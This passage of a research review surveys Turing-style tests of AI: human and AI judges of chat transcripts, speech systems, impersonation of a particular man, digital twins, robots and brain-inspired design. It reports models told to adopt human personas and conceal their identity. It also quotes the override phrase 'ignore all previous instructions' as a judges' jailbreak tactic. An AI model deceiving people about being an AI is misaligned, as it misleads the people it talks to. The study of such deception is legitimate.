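When human judges can't tell an AI from a person, AI judges can help show whether there is no difference or the humans missed it. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave AI systems 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which conversation in each pair had a human witness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate language model, at 77.9%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. The people who had judged the same games live were right 54.6% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that uses statistical patterns typical of language-model text, reached 89.4%.

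The 78% figure averages easy and hard cases. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.8% of the time against machines without a persona, but only 59.0% of the time against machines with the persona. Human judges' accuracy fell from 68.5% to 39.9%. So the persona that misled people also removed most of the cues the best language model relied on. GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona, but it recognised ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 always did. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero is more a detector of language models than of AI in general.

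The comparison with people calls for caution for two reasons. The AI judges are newer than the models they were judging, and may have seen text from those models in training. They also read finished conversations, so they benefited from human judges' questions without having to think of their own. Results from text may also not carry over to other media. For recorded speech, *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that nine AI judges averaged 45%, compared with 73% for people.

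*Beyond pass or fail* examined the same problem with written answers. In its experiments, 3,824 people each read a short story involving something like irony or deception, and then two correct explanations of what a character meant or was thinking, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Half of the participants had to identify the person's explanation, and the rest had to identify the machine's.

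A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typos could identify the source of an answer 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5. People did much worse. On a measure of sensitivity where 0 means guessing, they scored 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5 when they had to find the machine's answer, and 1.10 and 0.27 when they had to find the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when judging its own answers. People's scores fell partly because they still treated a long answer as a sign of AI, which had worked well with GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers weren't longer than people's.

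Nobody told GPT-4 or GPT-5 to write like a person in these experiments, so their texts were probably easier to identify than those of a model playing a character. But GPTZero's results suggest that text written in a persona also shows signs of machine authorship. Human judges could not tell the models that passed from people, even though the models' text still differed from human text. Fooling human judges is enough for Turing's test, which measured how often a human interrogator went wrong, but it would not be enough if the judges could use detection software.

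### Is the matter settled?

Rapaport (2026), a philosopher and computer scientist, observes that people still disagree about whether language models have passed and what it would mean if they had. Some of the disagreement about whether they have passed concerns older models. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and other LLMs in the Turing Test*, disputes another researcher's conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails, and also the claim that nobody had yet run even a minimally serious test. For newer models, the main objections concern short games, untrained judges and the persona.

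The fifteen-minute study weakens the objection that five minutes is too short, because judges given three times as long still didn't catch the models. The test in the Metaculus question about general AI is much longer, at two hours, and over that time a model might contradict itself or run out of convincing personal detail. The Finnish games ran for 30 to 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions, so they didn't involve long questioning.

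The judges are a more serious weakness. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting them. This is some evidence that experts would not do much better, although knowing about language models is not the same as being practised at exposing them. In *Beyond pass or fail*, however, frequent chatbot users were better at finding the machine's answer, and they relied less on the length of the answers.

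Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model abandon its role. A skilled judge might use these tactics, but few judges in the study tried either. Those who did may have been better judges in general, so we can't be sure that the tactics themselves helped. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts in AI or psychology, rewarding correct verdicts, letting judges practise with feedback, and extending games to an hour or more. There seems to be no 2026 study with expert judges or with an hour or more of continuous questioning. The group test comes closest on expertise, since 13 of its 17 participants worked or studied in computing, but they faced weak models for only three minutes.

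Critics can credit part of the success to the researchers who wrote the persona. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This is reasonable, but the system that passed was still GPT-4.5 together with a prompt that people had selected from several. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires.

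The Finnish study suggests that newer models can write much of their own prompt. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt. The result described a young Finnish adult who answers briefly, hesitates, forgets details and avoids lists. The researchers then added one instruction, to match the length of the human's answer. This removed a possible giveaway, but they say they don't know how much it helped.

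A related complaint is that the persona wins through superficial stylistic tricks. Jones and Bergen think tricks alone can't explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other chat. But a machine can still win that comparison if the judge goes by style, as ChatGPT 5.2 often did with colloquial Finnish. Deeper questions can still expose a model. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model used the right slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

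Turing expected interrogators to ask about chess, arithmetic and poetry, so a machine would need broad intellectual ability to pass. Jones and Bergen's judges rarely asked such questions, and lack of knowledge was one of their more reliable signs that they were talking to a human. Jones and Bergen therefore read the test as a measure of humanlikeness, and would treat it as only one kind of evidence about intelligence. Rapaport instead argues that Turing was right, and that whether we take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". On his view, the judges' reactions are central even if their reasons are poor.

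A pass also depends on when the test takes place, because people's expectations of AI change. Finnish judges still took colloquial language as a sign of a human after models had learned to write it, and readers of GPT-5's answers still looked for the long-windedness of GPT-4. If people learn better clues, the same model that passed in 2026 could fail a few years later.

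## How close are AI systems in speech, vision, individual behaviour and bodily action?

Outside live text chat, AI systems come closest to passing for human when they give short answers about words and pictures. They clearly fail when people listen to them speak. One system imitated a particular man well enough to fool some of his friends, but the study was too small to show how good the imitation was. The evidence on bodily action is the weakest, because most of the experiments measure whether a robot's movements are useful, natural or expressive rather than whether people can tell them from a person's.

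### Short answers about words and pictures

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of behaviour with the same method, collecting 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models. Three tasks mainly involve language: writing a caption for a photograph, giving a word related to a cue word, and holding a conversation. The other three mainly involve vision: naming the dominant colour in a picture, naming three things in it, and looking around it. For the last task, an eye tracker recorded where people looked, and each model produced a sequence of points. Judges saw each sequence drawn over the picture as points joined by lines.

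Altogether, 1,916 people and 10 AI judges made 72,191 judgements. A judge saw one answer at a time and said whether it came from a person or a machine. Half of the answers came from each. Zhang and colleagues summarise the results by averaging two rates:

imitation detectability = ½ × (share of human answers judged human + share of machine answers judged machine)

A judge who guesses scores 0.5 on average, and one who is always right scores 1. For example, people recognised 67% of the human-written captions and 46% of the machine-written ones, so the detectability was about 0.57. The table gives the scores as percentages. Its AI judges are simple classifiers, which are statistical programs that learn from labelled examples.

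| Task | Human answers that people recognised | Machine answers that people recognised | People's average | AI judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% | 94% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% | 66% |
| Dominant colour | 55% | 61% | 58% | Below people's |
| Naming objects | 53% | 63% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% | 80% |

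Human judges did only slightly better than guessing in every task, even though they were paying attention. Some of the answers they saw were deliberately bad, such as a caption that repeated one random word, and on average they recognised more than 75% of these as the work of a machine.

Many of the models in these averages are old or can do only one of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, which handles text and images, on all six tasks without training it for any of them. Its detectability ranged from 0.44 for naming objects to 0.56 for eye movements. A score below 0.5 means judges were wrong more often than right, as they were with GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's games. So one general model could already imitate people across all six tasks, at least in answers this short.

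The scores depend on what the judges know as well as on how good the imitation is, which is a particular problem with eye movements. When Zhang and colleagues moved a sequence of eye movements to a different picture, judges were right only 50% of the time. They were right 82% of the time when the "eye movements" stayed at one random point. People can apparently spot a grossly abnormal pattern but know little about what is normal for a given picture. A model that passes this test may therefore still look at pictures quite differently from a person. Captions are a fairer test because everyone knows how people describe things.

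Mueller's distinction between competence and resemblance applies to captioning too. The captioning model GIT scored higher than its rival BLIP on a standard measure of caption quality, but judges mistook BLIP's captions for human ones more often. Better scores on ordinary vision tests therefore don't show that a model is getting closer to passing for human.

A more basic limitation is that the judges couldn't ask questions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version of the conversation task, in which a judge used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5 for up to 20 exchanges. The judges were right every time. GPT-3.5 sometimes said it was an AI program, and the length and timing of its replies may also have given it away. They then tried LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, in 188 games with 28 people. Judges sometimes got it wrong, but they did better the more messages they exchanged.

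Both models are weaker than the ones that later fooled judges in live games, so the result is only weak evidence about current systems in text. It shows that a machine can look human in a transcript and still fail under questioning. The vision tasks here have only had the easier kind of test, in which judges can't question the model. A judge who could ask a model why it had noticed the train before the tracks, or what it expected to happen next, might identify it much more easily.

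### What AI judges notice

AI judges beat people in five of the six tasks, often by a wide margin. In the captioning task, the classifier did much better than people, even though only the people saw the photograph. In the conversation task, the classifier did better from single sentences than people did from whole conversations. The 94% for word association is probably inflated, because some of the classifiers represented words in the same way as the model that had chosen them, which made that model's answers very easy to recognise.

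People and classifiers also differed in which models they detected most easily. When two copies of the chatbot Blenderbot talked to each other, people judged them human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for two real people. But the classifier detected Blenderbot more easily than any other language model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people focus on the overall sense of a conversation rather than the statistics of individual sentences.

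Part of the classifiers' advantage came from training on thousands of labelled answers, while most of the people had never practised. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two after equally short training, people were better at judging captions and colours, about level on conversation, and still behind on word association, objects and eye movements. Classifiers also did worse when tested on models whose answers they hadn't been trained on, though they still beat people at captions and word association. In practice, a detector will often have to judge answers from models that weren't in its training data.

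Without special training in these tasks, ChatGPT was a better judge than people in all three vision tasks, but people beat it by almost ten percentage points on captions. Human and machine answers seem to be distinguishable in most of the tasks, though no single judge is best at telling them apart.

Human judges may also improve. Practice with feedback raised their accuracy in judging eye movements from 57.5% to 62%, but neither this gain nor those in the other tasks were statistically significant. A group of 33 AI experts was better than other people at recognising machine answers, but no better at recognising human ones. This is some reason to think expert judges would also do better in live conversation, although Jones and Bergen found that knowing about language models did not help judges there.

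### Speech

Spoken conversation is harder to imitate than text because the machine must get its voice right as well as its words. *Human or Machine?* tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and reply aloud. They included versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and several Chinese models. In a recording studio, 28 volunteers from ten countries and regions talked to the systems in English or Chinese about everyday subjects. For some recordings, a facilitator gave the machine a role, such as a friend just back from Europe, and told it not to reveal its identity. The volunteer then started the conversation.

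The researchers mixed these recordings with conversations between two people and with conversations that text-to-speech programs had produced from written scripts. In an online game, 397 people listened to clips and made 2,968 judgements about whether the second speaker was human. Most clips lasted 20 to 60 seconds.

None of the nine systems came close to passing. Listeners judged the best performer, Kimi-K1.5 in English, to be human 31% of the time, and the worst, Qwen3 in English, 7% of the time. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The ranking of the nine systems is uncertain because each received only about 60 judgements per language on average, but the gap between all of them and people is far too large to be chance.

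Listeners were right about 84% of the conversations with the nine systems. Their overall accuracy was lower, at 73%, because it also includes conversations between people (70%) and text-to-speech clips (64%). The text-to-speech programs were harder to spot than the nine systems, although they only read out scripts, many of which were lightly edited transcripts of real conversations. So an artificial voice can't be the nine systems' only problem. They also have to decide what to say and how to say it during a conversation.

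To find out what gave the systems away, 36 graduate students rated recordings on 18 features, from 1 for machine-like to 5 for human-like. The systems scored close to people on remembering what had been said, on staying coherent and on pronunciation. They did worse on several other features:

- Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they often stressed the wrong words or none.
- They rarely said "um", hedged with words like "probably", or made breathing sounds.
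- Their words conveyed less emotion than people's, and their voices conveyed even less than their words.
- They agreed, apologised and thanked people too much, and spoke in the style of formal writing.

In one example, a person mentions plans to travel in Korea for five days, and the system responds as if this were a wonderful achievement. A friend would be more likely to ask where in Korea they were going.

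These ratings are weaker evidence than the listeners' verdicts, because three experts reviewed them while knowing which speakers were machines, and changed 29% of the scores by an average of about two points. The experts may have corrected real mistakes, or may have adjusted the ratings to fit what they knew. The researchers still used the ratings to build a good detector. They trained an AI model to predict the ratings and then classify the speaker from its predictions, and it was right 96% of the time. The general-purpose AI judges in the same study had done worse than people, so the recordings contained cues that those models didn't use reliably.

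The test also left out some things that would have made the machines easier to detect. The researchers discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI. They removed many human conversations in which the speakers interrupted each other, because many of the systems couldn't yet imitate this. They also evened out the pauses between speakers, which hid slow replies. The listeners only overheard the conversation, so they couldn't test the machine by laughing, talking over it or suddenly changing the subject.

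On the other hand, the systems date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. More suitable training data might reduce the problems with rhythm, fillers and excessive politeness, although the study didn't test this. But the people most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar, so speech systems may have to improve just to keep their present success rate as listeners get used to them.

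### Passing for one particular person

In the Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues, all the players know one another, so an impersonator can't rely on the interrogator not knowing the person being imitated. The interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with a named friend and someone pretending to be that friend. They discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator then says which is the real friend.

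Identifying a person from their writing is difficult even when everyone is human. In 30 rounds among ten groups of friends, interrogators found the right person 17 times (57%), which is not significantly better than guessing. They mostly relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and how organised or outgoing the writer seemed.

Wellyanto and colleagues then built an AI system to impersonate one of the team. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro his results on a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Before each reply, the system also searched an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations between 2013 and 2024 and added the most relevant passages to the model's instructions. The researchers told the model to talk as he would, and didn't tell it about a game or a rival.

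Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that an AI was involved. In ten rounds, the AI competed with a friend who was also imitating him, and interrogators chose the AI seven times. In another twenty rounds, the AI competed with the man himself, and interrogators chose the AI seven times and him thirteen times.

With so few rounds, neither result differs significantly from an even split, so they don't show that the system imitates him better than his friends can, or that its imitation is imperfect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's success against the real man runs from 18% to 57%, so it could be a poor imitation or an excellent one. If its true success rate were 35%, a study would need roughly 85 independent rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%. The real man was also at a disadvantage, because he had to keep up two chats at once while a separate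 copy of the AI handled each chat.

The friends' comments help explain the AI's mistakes. It had learned his style but overdid it, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting. One friend noticed that it opened a conversation with a favourite phrase that he would normally save for the end. He would also have objected to being called incompetent, but the AI didn't when a friend said this to it. When the real man mentioned a trip to New Orleans for a bachelor party, the AI saw the message but didn't discuss the trip. Its instructions to stay on topic may explain some of this, but it also repeated itself despite being instructed not to.

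When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it. This is less impressive than fooling people who know one of the players is a machine. Players also had to stick to the topic, so they could not ask, for example, what the friend had given them for their last birthday. This rule makes the game possible between people who share many memories, but it excludes the questions most likely to expose an impostor.

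Wellyanto and colleagues describe two related projects that also used judges who knew the person being imitated. In the Individual Turing Test, acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to have come from that person. Current methods failed with these judges but did far better with strangers. In IMPersona, judges chatted with a single partner, and the best system reached a success rate of 44.4% after training on the person's messages. IMPersona found that this training worked better than instructions alone. The Individual Turing Test found that looking up old messages was better for reproducing opinions and preferences, so a convincing imitation may need both methods.

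### Predicting what a person will choose

Researchers can also test without a judge how well AI imitates a particular person. They build a "digital twin", a language model given information about that person, and compare its survey answers or choices in economic games with the person's own. This covers behaviour that rarely comes up in a chat, such as how someone divides money with a stranger.

AI systems have so far imitated individuals poorly. Peng and colleagues, as summarised by Wellyanto and colleagues, tested digital twins in 19 preregistered studies. Each twin had a real person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' responses and those of the real people was 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. The twins did only modestly better than a language model with no information about the individual.

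Peng and colleagues call one of the main problems insufficient individuation, meaning the twins don't differ from one another in the ways the real people do. A model can therefore get the average choice right and still be wrong about most individuals. For example, if 60% of people accept an offer in an economic game, a model that accepts it 60% of the time at random matches the group's acceptance rate but can't predict who will accept. Such a model could pass a test of typical human behaviour but not one of individual behaviour.

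In the Personal Imitation Game, emojis and catchphrases can fool a friend for ten minutes, but a machine can copy them without being able to predict the person's decisions. The digital twins' weak results suggest that predicting decisions is harder than copying style, although the two kinds of study used different models and different information about people.

### Moving like a person

Robots can get better at tasks without getting closer to passing a bodily Turing test. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) observes that developers still judge humanoid robots mainly by whether they complete a task. People also need to guess from a robot's movements what it is about to do, and they are sensitive to how speed and timing normally change with the task.

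Researchers have tried to measure how human a movement seems by using handshakes. *Human-Robot Handshaking* (2021), a review of the field, describes a test in which a person holds a stylus that moves as if someone were shaking it. The forces on the stylus come partly from an experimenter and partly from a computer model, and the person's judgements are used to grade how human the model seems. In another version, people compare the model's handshake with a human one to which researchers have added noise. The less noise it takes for the two to seem equally human, the closer the model is to passing. These methods can measure improvement in models that would all fail a comparison with an unaltered human handshake, but they cover only one movement.

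The recent experiment closest to a full Turing test with a robot provides little evidence about movement. In *AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025), 34 people interacted with IVO, a two-armed robot that can talk, drive around and grasp objects. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini controlled the robot for half of the participants, and a hidden person controlled it for the other half. The participants asked it about a university building and gave it a package to deliver. After each of four interactions, they said whether they thought an AI or a human was in control.

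Participants correctly judged whether a person or GPT-4o-mini was controlling the robot in 71 of 136 interactions (52%), which is close to chance. A better explanation for this than GPT-4o-mini seeming human is that the robot made the human operators seem like machines. Participants answered "human" in only 26% of the interactions with a person and 22% of those with the AI.

The setup made this likely, because the human operators typed their replies and the robot read them out in the same artificial voice that it used for the AI. The human and AI operators also triggered the same ready-made movements, so participants could only go by the words and their timing. A human operator who could steer the arm directly might have been easier to recognise, for example from a hesitation or an adjusted grip.

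*React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a test that would focus on such reactions. A judge interacts with a robot or other embodied agent for one minute without relying on speech, then decides whether a person is controlling it remotely or it is acting on its own. This would test bodily behaviour better than IVO's test does, but it still compares a machine with a person operating a machine. A robot could pass it and still be very easy to tell from a human body, which falls far short of what the Total Turing Test demands.

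Other researchers ask whether people can read emotions in a robot's movements. *PAMoR* (2026) describes a method for making the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot without a face, express emotion through movement. Raters watched a clip beside a neutral version of the same action and chose from eight emotions. Their first choice was correct 38% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In a separate collection of recordings, observers recognised the emotions of human actors from their bodies 44% of the time.

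Those two figures are close, but they come from different clips and raters. The human figure is also an average of results ranging from 12% for shame to 87% for sadness, so it would change a lot with a different choice of emotions. More importantly, people can recognise an emotion without mistaking the robot for a person, just as they can in a cartoon. *SocialHumanoid* (2026) has the same limitation, because it tested whether viewers could recognise emotion in the gestures a humanoid makes while speaking.

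It is also unclear which features of a movement make it seem human. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged how human a robot's movements looked as it wrote letters of the alphabet. Afterwards, they rated how much different features had influenced them. The positions the robot moved through (3.7 out of 5) and the order of its strokes (3.6) got the highest ratings, and speed got the lowest (2.8). But people don't always know what influences their judgements. Speed could also matter much more when a robot walks or catches a ball, because writing has unusually strict rules about position and order.

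Appearance is another obstacle, since a judge who sees metal can identify the robot without studying its movement. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) suggests a way to hide it, with an arena in which AI models write code to animate dots that each stand for one joint of a moving person. People readily see a walker in such dots and quickly notice when something is wrong. The models only produce animations, but researchers could record the joints of a robot and a person as dots and ask judges to compare them.

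Animation and video should not count as bodily action, because a video can look right while showing a grip that would drop the object. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) tested models that generate videos of robots at work. Videos from the better models fooled people more often. It then used a program trained on real robots to check whether a robot could carry out the movements shown. Most of the models that had scored well overall failed this check. Kling's videos passed only 9.88% of the time and Hailuo's 2.47%.

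All of these experiments involve humanlike action or robots working for people. None compares an artificial beaver or squirrel with a living one, so they can't show whether any system is close to passing the embodied Turing test that Zador and colleagues proposed. They also don't show that any robot is close to passing for a person in how it moves. The best results cover only expressive gestures, a shared robot body or handshakes, and each leaves out most of what a body does.

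### The best results side by side

The table gives the result most favourable to the machine for each kind of behaviour. The percentages cannot be compared across rows because the tests measure different things.

| Behaviour | Best result | Study and date | Main weakness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers in six language and vision tasks | Judges' average accuracy against GPT-4o was between 44% and 56%, depending on the task | Zhang and colleagues, September 2025 | Judges saw finished answers and couldn't ask questions |
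| Spoken conversation | Listeners took Kimi-K1.5 for human 31% of the time in English | *Human or Machine?*, February 2026 | Short clips that listeners only overheard, with systems from 2025 |
| Passing for a particular person in text | Friends chose the AI over the real man in 7 of 20 rounds | Wellyanto and colleagues, 2026 | One man, few rounds and no personal questions |
| Predicting a particular person's responses | Average correlation of 0.20 across 164 outcomes | Peng and colleagues, as summarised by Wellyanto and colleagues, 2026 | Compares answers and choices, with no judge |
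| Controlling a robot that talks and fetches | Judges were right 52% of the time | Hriscu and colleagues, 2025 | Same voice and movements for both operators, and judges mostly answered "AI" |
| Expressing emotion through movement | Raters recognised the emotion 38% of the time, compared with 44% for human actors elsewhere | *PAMoR*, August 2026 | Measures whether people can read the movement, not whether it passes for human |

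## Does passing the broader tests require imitating the brain?

Only the Turing++ questions, the NeuroAI Turing Test and the decathlon's biovalidity tests require a machine to resemble a brain. The other tests judge behaviour alone, so copying the brain is at most one way to pass them. Researchers disagree about how useful copying it would be. Several of AI's founding ideas came from brain research, but the LLMs that passed the text-only test draw less on that research than earlier systems did, and at least one prominent advocate of brain-like AI has changed his mind.

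### The case for copying animals

Zador and colleagues argue that AI needs new ideas from neuroscience because animals are still far better than machines at controlling their bodies, coping with new situations and saving energy. Software can beat anyone at chess, but when they wrote, nobody had built an effective robot that could walk to a shelf, take down the chess set and lay out the pieces. They think neuroscience can supply principles for building one. One such principle is partial autonomy, in which the lower levels of a control system keep working when the higher levels send no instructions. Another is amortized control, in which a slow planning process first produces a movement and a fast reflexive system later takes over.

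Their examples of inflexibility come from systems trained for a single task. A program that plays the video game Breakout better than people can fail badly if someone slightly changes the rules, or even just a few pixels. A self-driving car trained to avoid crates falling off trucks may treat an empty plastic bag as equally dangerous, because it has no knowledge of plastic bags. They think animals cope better because evolution and early development give them general knowledge of how the world works before they meet a particular problem.

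Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to power a human brain, at about 20 watts, for some 5,700 years. This comparison favours the brain because it leaves out the energy used by evolution, and because developers train a model once and then run many copies. But the designs also differ. A nerve cell uses far more energy when it fires than when it is silent, and a typical cell in the cortex may fire less than once a second.

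Some of these arguments matter more than others for Turing-style tests. None of the tests limits how much power a machine may use, so energy efficiency matters mainly for a robot that has to carry its own computer and battery. The argument about flexibility has weakened since Zador and colleagues submitted their paper in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. GPT-4o later did all six of the language and vision tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study without training for any of them. The argument about bodies has held up better, because there is still no good evidence that any robot moves almost well enough to pass for a person or an animal.

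### The 2023 panel at MIT

In October 2023, Poggio asked a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines whether neuroscience could still help AI (CBMM, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that for fifty years he had expected AI to work a bit better whenever it became a bit more like the brain, but that he no longer really believed this.

Hinton had come to think that digital models might be a better form of intelligence. Developers can make many identical copies of a model, and the models seem to pack more knowledge into fewer connections than brains do. He suggested that evolution could not have produced them because they use too much energy. He also rejected the common argument that brains learn from far fewer examples. People who made it were comparing an MIT student, who already knows a great deal, with a network that starts from nothing. The gap on a new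 task is much smaller when the student is compared with a large language model instead.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in neuroscience, agreed that the field had contributed hugely to AI, but thought it had perhaps passed its peak as a source of inspiration. He said that five years earlier he might have argued that machines needed bodies or simulated worlds to learn abstract concepts, but developers had trained them on the internet instead. He still saw room for ideas about memory. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought AI might borrow a few more big ideas from the brain, but warned that it is very hard to tell which facts about the brain matter.

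Pietro Perona, who works on computer vision at Caltech and Amazon, argued that bodies matter. A system that only predicts can rely on correlations, but one that acts needs causal knowledge, which Perona argued it can only get by doing experiments. His students had built software that could recognise about 100,000 species of plants and animals, better than any naturalist, yet no machine came close to even a poor biologist at designing an experiment and interpreting the results. This is a good argument for letting machines act in the world, but it doesn't show that they need to copy neurons, because a robot with an ordinary transformer could do experiments too.

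Hinton's argument has its own gap for Turing-style tests, because a better form of intelligence need not be humanlike, and a machine can fail by performing too well. Poggio (2022) had already argued in *Quest*, a talk at MIT, that there are infinitely many possible intelligences and that engineers are very unlikely to hit on one like ours by chance. He concluded that they would need neuroscience to build a system like the human mind.

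But engineers guide their search by training LLMs to predict what people write, which pulls the models towards human behaviour whether or not their inner workings are humanlike. This has been enough for short conversations. Whether the same approach can work for physical behaviour depends largely on data, and people have left behind far more text than recordings of how they grip, balance and reach. An audience member at the panel said he couldn't describe what his hands sense and do when he handles an object.

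Sutskever replied that robots had lagged because they were expensive and nobody had the data to train large networks for them, and that this was changing quickly. Hassabis proposed getting the missing data from realistic simulations and large collections of robot arms, and didn't expect this to be very hard. Three years later, robots still haven't passed a broad bodily test, although that doesn't show that more data won't work.

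The panel also exposed a disagreement about the plan to start with animals. Hinton recalled asking the psychologist Steven Pinker whether a complete understanding of the rat would take us more than halfway to understanding human intelligence. Pinker thought much less than halfway, while Hinton expected most biologists to say it would take us most of the way. Zador and colleagues' plan depends on the biologists being right. Perona called the question a matter of taste, since nobody can know the answer until the work is done.

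### What they have said since

In a 2024 lecture in Dublin, reported by Analytics India Magazine, Hinton repeated his new view that making networks more like brains no longer seemed to improve them. He added that AI might surpass us before we understand the brain. But he has also looked to biology for ways to save energy. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, described computers that would exploit the quirks of their own hardware, as brains do. Such computers would need a new learning algorithm, and exactly the same model could no longer run on different hardware.

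Hassabis still treats the brain as a standard. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he calls it the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible, and says we won't be sure a system is fully general until it can do everything the brain can. But he has no doubt that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's LLMs, will form the backbone of any AGI. So he uses the brain to judge what a machine should be able to do, but not necessarily to decide how to build it. He makes a partial exception for continual learning. In an interview that Versolexis reposted, he says the brain manages this "very elegantly", probably through things like sleep, while AI labs are still looking for a way to add new learning to a finished model.

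Zador still advocates brain-inspired AI, but in Brain Inspired's *BI 198 Tony Zador* (2024) he concedes that transformers are "almost a counterexample" to its successes, because they hardly resemble anything he expects to find in the brain. He now looks to biology for other lessons, such as how animals balance many goals at once and how a developmental "curriculum" helps them learn.

In Brain Inspired's *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026), Poggio says that it makes no sense to think the brain is a transformer, but that the two may share underlying principles. His main candidate for a shared principle is compositional sparsity, the idea that a complicated function can be built from simple ones that each depend on only a few variables. This would explain why networks with many layers can learn at all.

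Suppose a network has to approximate a function of *d* variables to within an error of *ε*. In the worst case, the number of parameters it needs grows roughly as:

parameters ≈ (1/ε)^d

With 8 variables and an error of 10%, that is 10⁸, or 100 million, parameters. For a tiny image of about 1,000 pixels it is 10¹⁰⁰⁰, far more than the number of protons in the universe. Suppose the function of 8 variables is really a tree. Four small functions each combine two of the inputs, two more combine those results in pairs, and a last one combines the remaining two results into the answer. Each of the seven functions has two variables and needs about 10² parameters, so the whole tree needs about 700, if we ignore how errors build up between levels.

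Poggio says this structure exists for every function that a computer can calculate efficiently, and therefore for everything an LLM does. He doesn't know whether it holds for the whole brain. He suspects that it does for language and mathematics, which depend on the cortex. He speculates that evolutionarily older parts of the brain may be harder to simulate, though he thinks some program could probably describe them. If he is right about the older parts, behaviour we share with fish would be harder to imitate than text.

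### Where the main advances came from

Five advances account for much of what current systems can do, and the older ones generally owe more to brain research.

Convolutional networks draw heavily on research into the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied the visual circuits of cats, where individual cells respond to small parts of the scene and later stages combine their signals. Similarly, each unit in the first layer of a convolutional network processes a small patch of the image, and later layers combine the results. Zador and colleagues credit Hubel and Wiesel's work with inspiring the networks that set off the recent boom in AI.

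**Reinforcement learning** has an equally strong connection, though as much to the study of behaviour as to the brain. The system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. Zador and colleagues trace the method directly to research on how animals learn and what their neurons do as they learn. In a 2022 talk, Poggio named reinforcement learning and deep learning as the two key algorithms behind successes such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

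Brain research contributed little to **backpropagation**, the algorithm used to train neural networks, although neurons inspired the networks themselves. After a network gives an answer, the algorithm works backwards from the error to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every connection slightly. Hinton says in an AIhub interview that the brain could probably have evolved to do this, but that he is beginning to think it uses something else. In a conversation on The Singju Post, he says we still don't know how the brain gets the information it needs to strengthen one connection and weaken another.

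Poggio's career shows how insisting on biological realism can hold research back. He didn't believe neurons could carry out backpropagation, so he didn't use it. His model of the visual system, HMAX, had several layers like the visual cortex, but it took its features from random pieces of images, and only the last layer really learned. He told the Brain Inspired podcast that he was right about the biology, in a sense, but wrong not to use the algorithm in machine learning. He now thinks his group has a plausible account of how neurons might do something similar to backpropagation, though experiments have yet to test it.

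Transformers have a weak, indirect connection to the brain. Their central mechanism, attention, lets the model give more weight to the parts of a text that matter most for the word it is processing. Zador and colleagues describe attention-based networks as "loosely inspired" by attention in the brain, while Poggio said in 2022 that transformers don't come directly from neuroscience. But some common components have biological roots. Hinton told the CBMM panel that layer normalisation, which keeps the activity in a layer within a steady range, was inspired by the way neurons inhibit one another. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, came from thinking about neurons that sometimes fail to fire.

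**Training on human feedback** takes little from the study of the brain beyond what reinforcement learning already took. People compare a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning then uses those predictions as the reward. The new part is the use of people's opinions. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* reports that Google Brain, an AI laboratory, invented the transformer in 2017, and that early work on human feedback also took place at Google's laboratories.

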